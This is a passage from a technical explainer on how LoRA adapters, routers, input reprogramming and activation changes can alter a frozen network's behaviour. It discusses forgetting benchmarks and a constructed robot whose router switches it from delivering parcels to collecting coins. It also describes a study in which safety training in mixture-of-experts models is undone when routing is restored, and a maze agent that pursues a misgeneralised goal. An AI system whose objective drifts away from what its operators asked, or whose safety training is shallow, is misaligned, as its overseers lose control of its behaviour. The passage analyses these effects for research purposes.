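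$$\lVert KD\rVert_F^2 = \sum_j \sigma_j^2\,\lVert Kv_j\rVert^2$$

The example has one direction, $(1, 0)$, with a squared strength of 2. The formula gives a squared change of 2 for the input $(1, 0)$ and zero for $(0, 1)$, which matches the table. The effect of an update depends on how strongly it responds to the inputs in question, so a low-rank update can do great damage if old inputs lie along its directions, and a high-rank update does none if no old inputs do. Some methods therefore project updates away from the directions of old inputs.

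### What low-rank updates can represent

How far can such updates change a whole network? Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, answer this for fully connected networks, in which every unit of a layer receives input from every unit of the layer before. Take a frozen network with $L$ layers of $D$ units each, and a target network with the same width and $\bar L$ layers, where $\bar L$ is no larger than $L$ and, for simplicity, divides it. Under mild conditions on the weights, LoRA can make the frozen network give exactly the target's output on every input in a bounded range, provided that the rank $R$ satisfies

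$$R \ge D \times \frac{\bar L}{L}$$

The conditions require certain matrices to be invertible, which they are with probability 1 if the weights are drawn at random from continuous distributions. The frozen network need not have learned anything related to the target.

The proof is easiest to follow for linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions or biases. The frozen network multiplies its input by the product $W_L \cdots W_1$, and the target multiplies it by a single matrix $\bar W$. Let $E = \bar W - W_L \cdots W_1$ be the difference that the adapters must supply, and let $\Delta_l$ be the low-rank update to layer $l$.

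1. Add the updates one layer at a time. The total change in the product is a sum of $L$ terms, one for each layer:
$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} (W_L \cdots W_{l+1})\,\Delta_l\,(W_{l-1}+\Delta_{l-1})\cdots(W_1+\Delta_1)$$
2. Each term contains an update of rank at most $R$, so the term itself has rank at most $R$. The whole sum can therefore reach rank $RL$.
3. If $RL$ is at least the rank of $E$, split $E$ into $L$ pieces of rank at most $R$.
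4. Starting with layer 1, choose each $\Delta_l$ so that its term equals its piece of $E$. This means multiplying the piece by the inverses of the matrices on either side of $\Delta_l$, which does not raise its rank. Zeng and Lee show that one can split $E$ so that the inverses needed along the way exist.

The terms then add up to $E$, and the adapted network computes $\bar W$ exactly. For networks whose nonlinear function replaces negative numbers with zero, Zeng and Lee divide the frozen layers into $\bar L$ groups and use each group to imitate one layer of the target. In all but the last layer of each group, they choose biases large enough to keep every number positive, so the nonlinear function has no effect and the linear argument applies.

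For example, suppose the frozen network has four layers of 16 units and the target has two. The required rank is $16 \times 2/4 = 8$. Each adapter then has $8 \times (16 + 16) = 256$ trainable parameters, as many as the matrix it modifies, so LoRA does not reduce the number of parameters to train. If the frozen network has 32 layers, rank 1 is enough. In both cases the adapters have 1,024 trainable parameters in total, twice the number of weights in the target. In tests with four frozen layers of 16 units, Zeng and Lee found that the error was close to zero from rank 8 upwards.

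They also prove that training only the later layers can be much weaker than LoRA. If the frozen network has random weights and its first layer stays fixed, training the other layers cannot make it match even a one-layer target network, with probability 1. The later layers cannot recover information that the first layer discarded. Rusu and colleagues found a similar limit when they retrained only the output layer of a Pong network. LoRA avoids this limit by modifying every layer, including the first.

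For transformers, a low-rank update with a rank of half the embedding size (the number of activations that represent each token) is enough to match any target model of the same size.

None of these results depends on the target network's objective, so at a sufficient rank, freezing the base weights doesn't rule out any objective that a network of the target's size could have. But the theorem only proves that a suitable update exists, not that training on a particular reward or dataset would find it. The proofs also use trainable biases, which many LoRA set-ups freeze, and the result for transformers omits skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer in real models.

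The ranks used in practice are usually far below the theorem's threshold. For an embedding size of 4,096, the threshold is rank 2,048, but *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual range as 8 to 64. At these ranks, there may be many targets that LoRA cannot match exactly. The limited rank constrains the composed system, but we can't tell from this alone how much the system's behaviour can change.

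### Thirteen trained parameters

An experiment with a much smaller update suggests that the change can be large. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduce TinyLoRA, which modifies a frozen matrix as follows:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + U S M V^\top, \qquad M = t_1 P_1 + \cdots + t_n P_n$$

The matrices $U$, $S$ and $V$ describe the strongest directions of $W$, and $P_1$ to $P_n$ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers $t_1$ to $t_n$. Many weight matrices can share these numbers, so thirteen numbers, or 26 bytes, can alter matrices throughout a model with more than seven billion parameters.

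Morris and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. With reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, training 13 parameters raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. They suggest that in supervised training the model has to store many irrelevant details of the solutions, while a reward signal separates out the information that matters for getting the answer right.

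The 15-point gain depends on the starting score. Another table in the same paper lists GSM8K scores of 88.2% for the untrained model, a figure taken from an earlier study, and 91.8% after training with 13 parameters, a gain of only 3.6 points. Harder problems leave more room for improvement. The table's average over six mathematics tests, including GSM8K, rises from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 55.2% with full fine-tuning.

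So the number of trained parameters is a poor guide to how much an update changes a model's behaviour, and even a tiny update can have a large effect. However, the experiment gives no evidence of a new objective. The model was already answering mathematics problems, and training rewarded correct answers. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, such as by making its answers longer. The effect also varies between models. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, and the Qwen models' original training may have included similar problems.

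The method works outside mathematics too. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained an ordinary LoRA model with reinforcement learning, then trained a TinyLoRA model to imitate it. The TinyLoRA models kept 84% to 97% of the LoRA models' performance in mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and writing database queries. These percentages include what the base model could already do, so they overstate how much of the improvement from training the TinyLoRA models kept.

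### Forgetting compared with full fine-tuning

Researchers measure forgetting under LoRA by testing old skills with the adapter in place. These tests show how much of the base model's ability survives while its weights stay frozen, but not what the model uses that ability for.

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics. For each subject, they used either a large amount of raw text or a smaller set of instructions with answers. The table shows average accuracy afterwards on three tests of common sense and elementary science, so a higher score means less forgetting.

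| Training material | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 54.5% | 61.7% (rank 256) |
| Code, instructions | 41.4% | 50.9% (rank 64) |
| Mathematics, raw text | 61.3% | 61.6% (rank 256) |
| Mathematics, instructions | 55.9% | 56.7% (rank 256) |

LoRA noticeably preserved the model's old skills when it learned code, but hardly at all when it learned mathematics. The model also learned less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. After training on raw code, the best LoRA model succeeded in 22.4% of attempts at a standard set of programming problems, compared with 26.3% for full fine-tuning. After training on raw mathematical text, the best GSM8K scores were 20.3% for LoRA and 29.3% for full fine-tuning. LoRA had a clear advantage at equal skill only when trained on coding instructions, where at rank 256 it matched the coding score of full fine-tuning and forgot less.

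Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, also compared models of equal skill. They trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on six tasks and found that LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, except at high learning rates, where it caused more. They traced the forgetting to "intruder dimensions", strong directions in the adapted matrix that resemble none in the original. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, they shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%, which suggests that the new skill hardly depended on those intruders being so strong.

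In other experiments, LoRA did not protect against forgetting. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-1.5B at almost identical levels of learning. On medical examination questions, it reports that the LoRA model learned 193 answers and forgot 286, while the fully fine-tuned model learned 191 and forgot 264.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, explains at least some of this disagreement. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, tried a range of learning rates for both methods on GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B and saved models at several points during training. For every LoRA model, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much, as long as full fine-tuning used the same optimizer as the model's original training. Biderman and colleagues had compared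 the methods only at each one's best learning rate for the new task. Liu and colleagues reproduced the earlier result when they did the same, but at a lower rate full fine-tuning also learned less and forgot less. This suggests that LoRA's advantage in the earlier comparison came largely from changing the model less, which full fine-tuning can also do, rather than from freezing the base weights.

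The choice of adapter also affects how much a model forgets. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, compared six adapter methods, tuning the learning rate separately for each. LoRA limited forgetting most consistently. PiSSA, a variant that starts training from the strongest directions of the original weight matrix, often caused more forgetting. Methods with similar scores on the new task could differ considerably in how much they disrupted the original model.

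LoRA and full fine-tuning also produce different results when a model learns several tasks in a row. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports average forgetting of 0.6% for BERT with LoRA and 19.9% with full fine-tuning. Although the LoRA models forgot less, they ended with lower average accuracy, 59.5% compared with 64.5%.

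By contrast, LoRA models lost earlier skills faster than fully fine-tuned ones when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter into the model before starting the next. The models with the lowest ranks did worst. Each task added its own intruder dimensions. Merging also means that every adapter after the first starts from weights already changed by earlier updates. Shuttleworth and colleagues take this as a reason to keep adapters separate.

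Merging may still be better than training a single adapter on every task in turn. In Wu's experiment, error on earlier tasks rose by an average of 0.157 with merged adapters and 0.300 with the single adapter, which each round of training overwrites.

The theoretical analysis by Marchetta and colleagues helps explain when LoRA has an advantage. In their two-layer network, LoRA reduced interference when training on the first task stopped before the hidden units had specialised in separate features. Raising the rank improved learning of the second task only until the adapter had as many dimensions as that task required. Beyond that point, a higher rank increased forgetting without improving learning.

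## Choosing which frozen module acts

Keeping a separate adapter for each task protects old skills only if the system uses the right adapter for each input. It needs a router to select an adapter or set how much each one contributes. Changing the router can change the system's behaviour even if the base weights and old adapters stay the same.

### Where the weights come from

Take a layer with frozen weights $W$ and one frozen adapter for each of $T$ tasks. If $x$ is the outside input and $z$ is what reaches the layer, the layer computes

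$$y = Wz + \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t(x)\,B_tA_tz$$

Here $a_t(x)$ is the weight on the adapter for task $t$, and $B_t$ includes the adapter's constant scale. Methods differ in how they set these weights:

- With a task label, someone outside the system names the task. That task's adapter gets weight 1 and the others get 0. Progressive networks and PackNet select their columns and masks in the same way.
- With a plain sum, every adapter has weight 1 on every input.
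- With a learned gate, a small trained network computes each weight from the input.
- With a fixed statistical router, the system compares the input with stored statistics about each task's training examples. No gradient training is involved.

Using a correct label to select the module guarantees that an old input still produces its old output. Summing all the adapters does not guarantee this, because each new adapter also adds a term to the layer's output on old inputs. Gates and statistical routers preserve the old output only if they keep weighting the modules the same way on old inputs.

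### Scores with and without a task label

Many published scores for continual learning assume that the system is given the correct task label. To make results easier to compare, *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of test. The paper illustrates them with images of handwritten digits, split into five tasks of two digits each (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on).

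In task-incremental learning, the network is given the digit pair and only has to choose between the two digits. In domain-incremental learning, it is not given the pair, but it only has to classify the digit as the first or second of its pair, which here means even or odd. In class-incremental learning, it has to identify the exact digit, so it must infer the task as well as solve it. The table shows average accuracy after all five tasks.

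| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.19% | 59.21% | 19.90% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 98.64% | 63.95% | 20.01% |
| Different units switched off for each task | 99.10% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Replay of generated images | 99.50% | 95.72% | 90.79% |

Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It seems to almost solve the problem when given a label, but does no better than an unprotected network without one. A network would score 20% if it recognised the last two digits perfectly and gave one of those two answers to everything else. The label hides this failure by ruling out eight of the ten answers in advance. The method in the third row has no score without a label because it cannot run without one.

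These differences don't measure selection errors alone, since the three tests also use different output layers. For a system that picks one frozen module per input, the effect of selection is easier to isolate. Let $\rho$ be the share of old-task inputs that reach the right module, and let $p$ and $q$ be the accuracy on inputs that reach the right and wrong modules. The system's accuracy on the old task is

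$$\rho p + (1-\rho)q$$

Supplying the label sets $\rho$ to 1, so the test measures only $p$. If $p$ is 95%, $q$ is 10% and the router picks the right module 70% of the time, the system scores 95% in the labelled test but 69.5% when deployed.

### Adding up frozen adapters

*Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced O-LoRA, which works without a task label by adding up all the adapters. It freezes each adapter after its task and penalises the next one for overlapping with the directions of earlier adapters. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared it with IncLoRA, which adds a new adapter for each task without the penalty, and SeqLoRA, which trains a single adapter on one task after another.

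After 15 tasks, the language model T5-Large averaged 61.2% accuracy with IncLoRA and 69.6% with O-LoRA. Training a separate model for each task gave 78.1%. Summed adapters also affected knowledge unrelated to the new tasks. An instruction-following version of LLaMA-7B scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing gives 25%. After further training on a sequence of text-classification tasks, it scored 28.6% with IncLoRA and 33.6% with O-LoRA.

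O-LoRA's penalty reduces the damage but cannot rule it out. *The Geometry Is the Memory* (Heidari, Veasey and Tepper, 2026) gives a counterexample. Suppose the old adapter reads the first number of its input and adds it to the first output, while the new adapter reads the second number and adds it to the second output. The two adapters do not overlap. But if an input from the old task is $(1, 1)$, the new adapter still adds 1 to the second output, and a later layer sensitive to that number may give a different answer. As with any low-rank update, the damage depends on the response to old inputs, which is not determined by keeping the new adapter at right angles to the old ones.

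### A gate that needs protection

*Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Language Models* (Liang and Li, 2025) describes GainLoRA, a method that gives each adapter its own gate. The gate averages the embeddings of the input's tokens and passes the average through a small network that outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training on a new task adjusts only the new adapter and its gate.

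The new gate should stay close to zero on old inputs, but the old training examples are no longer available to train it to do this. Liang and Li therefore store the main directions of the old inputs at each layer of the gate. They choose starting weights that make the gate output zero along those directions, then remove the part of each later update that would change its response to them.

They tested these constraints with T5-Large on 15 tasks from SuperNI, which include summarisation, question answering and sentiment analysis. Forgetting, measured as the drop from each task's best score in points out of 100, was 2.26 with both constraints and 30.32 with the gate's updates unconstrained. It was 19.15 for O-LoRA, which trains its adapters in the same way but has no gates. An unconstrained gate was thus worse than no gate, even though the old adapters were frozen in all three systems. The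 opposite was true with Llama-2-7B and another way of training the adapters, where forgetting was 5.68 with unconstrained gates and 11.23 with a plain sum.

### Latent-LoRA's statistical router

Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-LoRA*, replace the trained gates with statistics. After each task, their system does the following:

1. It averages the token embeddings of each training example, using the base model's frozen embedding layer. Call the result $\phi(x)$.
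2. It sorts these averages into five clusters and represents each cluster by a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around its centre. The mixture of the five gives the task's density, $p(\phi(x) \mid t)$, which is high where the task's examples are common.
3. It updates an estimate of how widely examples spread around their task's average. All tasks share this estimate.

For a new input, the router treats all tasks as equally likely beforehand and gives each adapter the weight

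$$p(t \mid x) = \frac{p(\phi(x) \mid t)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} p(\phi(x) \mid s)}$$

The adapters are also unusually small. In T5-Large, each has 147,000 trainable parameters, compared with 2.36 million for the ordinary LoRA baseline. Each adapter consists of a square matrix $R_t$ that acts within the strongest directions of the frozen weight matrix, and the system blends these matrices according to the router's weights.

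The table gives results for T5-Large on the first ordering of the SuperNI tasks. All the methods freeze the base model, but SeqLoRA does not preserve its earlier adapters, so its forgetting comes partly from overwriting. The other methods in the table leave the old adapters unchanged.

| Method | Earlier adapters | How the system combines them | Average final score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
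| SeqLoRA | Overwritten | Single adapter | 8.64 | 48.41 |
| IncLoRA | Frozen | Plain sum | 13.08 | 42.26 |
| O-LoRA | Frozen | Sum, with a penalty on overlap | 27.91 | 17.23 |
| InfLoRA | Frozen | Sum, with new adapters trained to avoid old tasks' gradients | 39.02 | 8.02 |
| GainLoRA | Frozen | Learned gates | 46.77 | 2.14 |
| Latent-LoRA | Frozen | Statistical router | 48.60 | 0.01 |

IncLoRA forgot almost as much as SeqLoRA, so freezing the old adapters helped very little when the system simply added new ones. Liang and Li measured similar forgetting in their own experiments: 41.93 for IncLoRA, 19.15 for O-LoRA, and 2.26 and 2.40 for two versions of GainLoRA.

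Latent-LoRA differs from the other methods in both its adapters and its router, but Rahimi Azghan and colleagues also tested it without the router, adding up all its adapters. Forgetting was then 12.94, so most of the improvement over O-LoRA came from routing. When they also removed the penalty on overlap, forgetting rose to 30.11.

The near-zero result depends on tasks that are easy to tell apart. These models learn from prompts that contain instructions, and in Wang and colleagues' version each prompt defines the task and lists the possible answers. Even without an official task label, a system can therefore receive a strong hint about which task it faces. Latent-LoRA's router identified the SuperNI tasks almost perfectly but was less certain on a second collection of 15 classification tasks, where forgetting was 0.57 and 0.73 in the two orderings. Rahimi Azghan and colleagues expect difficulty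 with tasks whose inputs overlap heavily, such as two sentiment tasks that differ only in subject matter.

### Two channels for change

Rahimi Azghan and colleagues point out that once all the adapters are frozen, performance on old tasks can change for only two reasons. The router can give weight to the wrong adapter, or adapters can interfere with one another when the system blends them.

Adding a task can change an old adapter's weight even if the router has no trained parameters. Suppose an input from task 1 has densities of 6, 3 and 1 under the first three tasks, so the first adapter gets a weight of 0.6. If adding a fourth task contributes a density of 10 for that input, the total rises from 10 to 20 and the first adapter's weight falls to 0.3, although the input, the first adapter and the first task's density are unchanged. In practice the old densities can change too, because every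 new task changes the shared estimate of spread.

To limit the second channel, Latent-LoRA penalises overlap between adapters. Rahimi Azghan and colleagues prove an upper bound on the overlap between the changes that two adapters make to a layer's output, but the bound does not limit the size of those changes. A wrong adapter with substantial weight can still change the output greatly in a direction that the right adapter does not use, as in Heidari and colleagues' counterexample.

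The two-channel account also assumes that old adapters stay frozen, but not every system with a statistical router keeps them frozen. *CaLLM* (Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren, 2026) stores an average embedding for each adapter and loads the adapter whose average is closest to the incoming batch. During training, a batch that resembles an earlier one trains the old adapter further. If the pool of adapters is full, a batch unlike any before it overwrites the least-used adapter. Celik and colleagues report that their router prevents such losses in practice by grouping similar tasks together.

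### Keeping an adapter and using it correctly

ContLoRA, an image-recognition system by Heidari and colleagues, makes it possible to measure how much a system loses between storing an adapter and using it. It trains a LoRA adapter inside a frozen vision model for each task, which is a group of image classes. Its router stores the average features of each class, computed by the frozen model without adapters, and one shared estimate of spread. For each image, the router selects the three tasks with the highest densities and normally gives each of their adapters a weight of one third. A single classifier then chooses among all the classes learned so far.

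Heidari and colleagues derive a bound on the router's errors. Let $\hat p_i$ be the stored density for task $i$ and $u$ an image's features. If the router picks only the most likely task, the probability of a wrong choice on an image from task $i$ is at most

$$\sum_{j\ne i}\int \min\{\hat p_i(u),\hat p_j(u)\}\,du \;+\; \delta_i$$

The router can make a mistake only where some other task's density is at least as high as task $i$'s. For each other task $j$, the integral measures the overlap between the two densities, which is an upper bound on how often images drawn from $\hat p_i$ would fall where task $j$'s density is at least as high. Adding the integrals accounts for all the other tasks. The term $\delta_i$ corrects for the difference between the stored density and the distribution of real images. With two other tasks, overlaps of 0.03 and 0.05, and a correction of 0.02, the router would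 be wrong at most 10% of the time.

The bound must be recalculated for each new task, because each one adds competitors and changes the shared spread. Heidari and colleagues do not estimate the correction term for their own system. The bound also covers only the choice of adapter, not the final classification.

Their experiments on three image collections, CIFAR-100 (everyday objects), ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) and CUB-200 (birds), show how far the two can diverge. They also tried a second router, which fits a separate mixture of distributions to each task with no shared spread. The table compares the two routers using the same adapters and classifier.

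| Measurement | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True task among the top three, separate mixtures | 93.5% | 65.7% | 92.4% |
| True task among the top three, shared spread | 96.2% | 83.5% | 98.1% |
| Accuracy, separate mixtures | 88.71% | 72.73% | 86.99% |
| Accuracy, shared spread | 88.55% | 73.33% | 86.99% |
| Accuracy with the true task supplied | 96.90% | 86.15% | 89.81% |

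On ImageNet-R, the router with a shared spread included the right adapter for an extra 17.8% of images, but accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. On the other two collections, including the right adapter more often did not improve accuracy. One likely reason is that the classifier learned from the features of each adapter alone at full strength, but in use it receives features from a blend of three. The system also classifies some images correctly with the wrong adapter. When the router picked a single adapter on ImageNet-R, it chose the right task for 69.7% of images, but the system classified 71.12% correctly.

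How the system combines the adapters can matter far more than which ones it selects. In an earlier version with a different classifier, giving the same three selected adapters a weight of 1 each instead of one third reduced ImageNet-R accuracy from 70.52% to 44.36%.

Supplying the true task raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 88.55% to 96.90%, so the stored adapters retained abilities that the system did not fully use. This gap includes both kinds of loss, because the version with a known task also runs one adapter at full strength instead of blending three. Routing is not always more accurate. On ImageNet-R, a system that added up all its adapters reached 75.15%, although it also stored features from old images to readjust its classifier.

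### Random weights and learned masks

In the extreme case, the frozen weights contain no knowledge of any task. Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Supermasks in Superposition*, start with a random network and never train its weights. In each layer, all the weights have the same size and only their signs vary at random. For task $i$, training searches for a mask $M^i$ that keeps some connections and removes the rest, so the network computes

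$$f(x, W \odot M^i)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each weight by 0 or 1. A large random network contains so many possible subnetworks that some of them perform well. On 100 tasks made from ImageNet, each with ten classes, one version averaged 88.68% with labels, compared with 92.55% for separately trained networks.

A mask can reverse a choice, as the low-rank update did in the braking example. If an obstacle signal reaches the vehicle's "brake" score through two connections with weights $+1$ and $-1$, a mask that keeps only the first makes the vehicle more likely to brake, and one that keeps only the second makes it less likely.

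Without a label, the system has to infer which mask to use. It runs the network with all $k$ masks mixed together, each with a weight of $\alpha_i = 1/k$. It then measures the entropy of the output, which is low when the network strongly favours one answer, and calculates how the entropy would change if each $\alpha_i$ rose slightly. The system chooses the mask whose increase in weight would reduce entropy fastest. This takes a single gradient calculation, however many masks there are.

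Wortsman and colleagues used this method on up to 2,500 versions of the handwritten-digit task, each with the image's pixels shuffled differently. After 250 versions, accuracy was 94.91%, counting every answer under a wrongly inferred task as an error. They also report that task inference fails on harder problems when the network is overconfident under the wrong mask. Confidence is only a proxy for choosing the right task, and the frozen weights cannot correct a bad choice.

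### From accuracy to objective

Routing can also change what kind of behaviour a system shows. In the layers of a mixture-of-experts language model, trained routers send each token to a few subnetworks called experts. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* that safety training can work by changing the routing while leaving some unsafe experts uncorrected. Safety gains made this way collapsed when the original routing was restored.

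A constructed example shows how a router can change a system's objective. A robot has a frozen policy that always delivers its parcel. Engineers add a second policy that collects coins and train a router to choose between the two policies, rewarding it only for coins. Each episode ends when the robot has delivered a parcel or picked up a coin. The engineers then run 100 episodes in which a job sheet specifies a delivery, and the router calls the coin policy in 80 of them.

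| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the delivery policy when a label calls it | 100% | 100% |
| Parcels delivered by the whole system | 100 | 20 |
| Coins collected by the whole system | 0 | 80 |

The forgetting measure is zero when a label is supplied and 80 points when it isn't. Something has changed in the second case, but we can't tell from this measure whether the router is making mistakes or the system has a new objective.

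Suppose that in those 80 episodes the light was poor, which blurred the job sheet, and a coin was within reach. In the other 20, the sheet was clear and there was no coin. Two different routers would produce exactly these results. One calls the coin policy whenever the sheet is blurred, perhaps because the coin training took place in poor light. The other calls it whenever a coin is within reach. Tests that vary the light and the coins separately tell them apart:

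| Situation | Router that depends on the sheet | Router that depends on coins |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred sheet, coin within reach | Coin | Coin |
| Clear sheet, coin within reach | Parcel | Coin |
| Blurred sheet, no coin | Nothing | Parcel |
| Clear sheet, no coin | Parcel | Parcel |

The router that depends on the sheet is making a routing mistake. It calls the delivery policy whenever the request is legible, but when the sheet is blurred it sends the robot looking for coins, even if there are none. With the other router, the system's objective has changed. The system collects coins wherever they are available, however clear the delivery request is, and this pattern predicts its choices in new situations. The 20 deliveries are weak evidence that it still favours parcels, because no coins were available in those episodes.

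A statistical router could produce either pattern, even without a reward for coins. If scenes with coins resemble its stored coin examples more than its stored delivery examples, it will call the coin policy there regardless of the job sheet.

The two faults need different repairs. If the router depends on the sheet, better lighting or a sharper camera would restore the deliveries. If it depends on coins, a sharper camera might only help the robot find more coins, and the engineers would have to change how the router selects a policy.

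## Changing what a frozen network receives

A new module can redirect a single frozen network without a router by rewriting its input, as in $f(g(x))$, or the activations between its layers. Experiments with image classifiers show that altering the input can make a network perform a different task. Altering activations can change where a maze-solving agent goes.

### A photograph classifier that counts squares

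Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, took six networks trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories and gave them other tasks without changing any weights. They put an input map $g$ before each network $f$ and an output map $h$ after it, so the composed system computes

$$y = h(f(g(x)))$$

The input map places a small image from the new task at the centre of a larger one. The border around it is a coloured pattern that is the same for every input, and training adjusts only this pattern. The output map is a fixed list that assigns ImageNet categories to the new answers. In one task, the small image contains between one and ten squares, and the system must count them. The answer "white shark" means three squares, and "ostrich" means ten.

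The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the six networks on images not used in training.

| New task | Networks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Counting squares | Trained on ImageNet | 97.63% to 99.99% |
| Handwritten digits | Trained on ImageNet | 94.96% to 97.53% |
| Handwritten digits with shuffled pixels | Trained on ImageNet | 96.78% to 97.17% |
| Small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | Trained on ImageNet | 58.58% to 69.11% |
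| Handwritten digits | Untrained, with random weights | 10.32% to 93.25% |

Shuffling the pixels removed any resemblance between the digits and photographs, yet accuracy stayed about the same, so the method does not depend on the new task looking like the old one. Training the network on images altered to cause mistakes, a common defence, also made almost no difference, and a network trained this way still reached 97.52% on the digits.

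A fixed border can have this effect only because the networks are nonlinear. For example, a small frozen network might compute $\phi(u_1) - \phi(u_2)$, where $\phi$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The new task is to tell the input $(1, 1)$ from $(-1, -1)$, and the new module may only add the same constant vector to both inputs.

| Added constant | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
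| None | 0 | 0 |
| (0, −2) | 1 | 0 |
| (−2, 0) | −1 | 0 |

Without a constant, the network gives both inputs the same output. The constant $(0, -2)$ keeps the second unit switched off, so the network's output for $(1, 1)$ is positive. The constant $(-2, 0)$ switches off the first unit and makes that output negative. A linear network that computed $u_1 - u_2$ would still give both inputs the same output, 2 with the first constant and −2 with the second.

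### Why untrained networks seemed to resist

Five of the six untrained networks scored below 46% on the digits, where guessing gives about 10%. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that a network's original task matters for reprogramming, but they also suggested that random weights may simply be badly scaled. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (Englert and Lazić, 2022) supports the scaling explanation with both theory and experiments.

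Their theorem concerns a network with $d$ inputs and one layer of $k$ hidden units, whose random weights stay fixed:

$$N(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,\phi(w_j^\top x)$$

The new task has two classes, represented by a pattern of positive and negative numbers and its exact opposite. Noise flips each sign with a probability somewhat below one half. The new module adds a constant list $p$ to every input, so hidden unit $j$ receives $w_j^\top x + w_j^\top p$. The second term acts as an extra bias, and the proof chooses these biases as follows:

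1. Sort the hidden units into those whose responses push the output towards the correct class and those that push it the wrong way.
2. Give the helpful units an extra bias of zero and the unhelpful ones a negative bias, which reduces their contribution.
3. Find a $p$ that produces all these biases at once. If $k$ is no larger than $d$, such a $p$ exists with probability 1.

The constant $(0, -2)$ in the small example does the same thing by silencing the second unit. Englert and Lazić prove that the expected accuracy comes arbitrarily close to 100% as $d$ grows, provided the network's width, the size of the inputs and the difficulty of the task don't grow too quickly with $d$.

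Their experiments used six larger image networks with batch normalisation. In an untrained network, the stored mean and variance normally start at 0 and 1, so the rescaling does nothing. Englert and Lazić set them by passing 50 images of random pixels through each network, then froze everything. In one set-up, five of the networks classified handwritten digits with between 88.8% and 91.8% accuracy, and the sixth reached 72.0%. ResNet-101 V2 reached 90.9%, compared with 17.56% in the 2018 experiments. Part of this improvement may have come from blending a faint, enlarged digit with the learned pattern instead of framing a small digit with it.

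The two papers are therefore compatible. Trained networks were easier to reprogram and more accurate, but much of the untrained networks' failure seems to have come from poor scaling rather than a lack of learned features. Wortsman and colleagues had already obtained useful functions from random weights by masking the weights instead of changing the inputs.

Training can also make a network impossible to reprogram for some tasks. Englert and Lazić prove that if a network with one hidden layer trains for long enough on two cleanly separated classes, every unit that remains active lines up with one of two directions. If the output map is fixed in advance, accuracy on some new tasks then approaches chance, whatever constant the module adds. The original training causes this resistance, so freezing a network is not enough to produce it.

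Later work treats the input and output maps as a general method for reusing models. According to *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (2026), the input map determines which of its original labels the frozen model gives, and the output map translates that label. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (2025) describes language model prompts the same way, because a prompt also changes the input to a frozen model.

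However, a new task is not necessarily a new goal. A classifier gives one answer per image and does not respond to what happens next. When it counts squares, its outputs have a new use, but it does not vary its actions with the circumstances to reach a particular result. Evidence about goals therefore has to come from a system that acts.

### A maze agent with two goals

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. It came from the same project as the CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

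To find out whether this choice follows a pattern, Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the path to the cheese forks from the path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be that accurate. A statistical model reached 82.4% accuracy using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and path distances from the fork to the cheese. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these was larger. Straight-line distance should not matter to an agent that takes the shortest route, and the researchers infer that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it.

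One set of weights supports two goals, and the situation influences which one the agent pursues. Moving the cheese can change where the agent goes, even without adding a new module.

The researchers then looked for where the network represents the cheese. About halfway through its layers, 32,768 activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. They inspected the channels by eye and found eleven whose high values followed the cheese when it moved.

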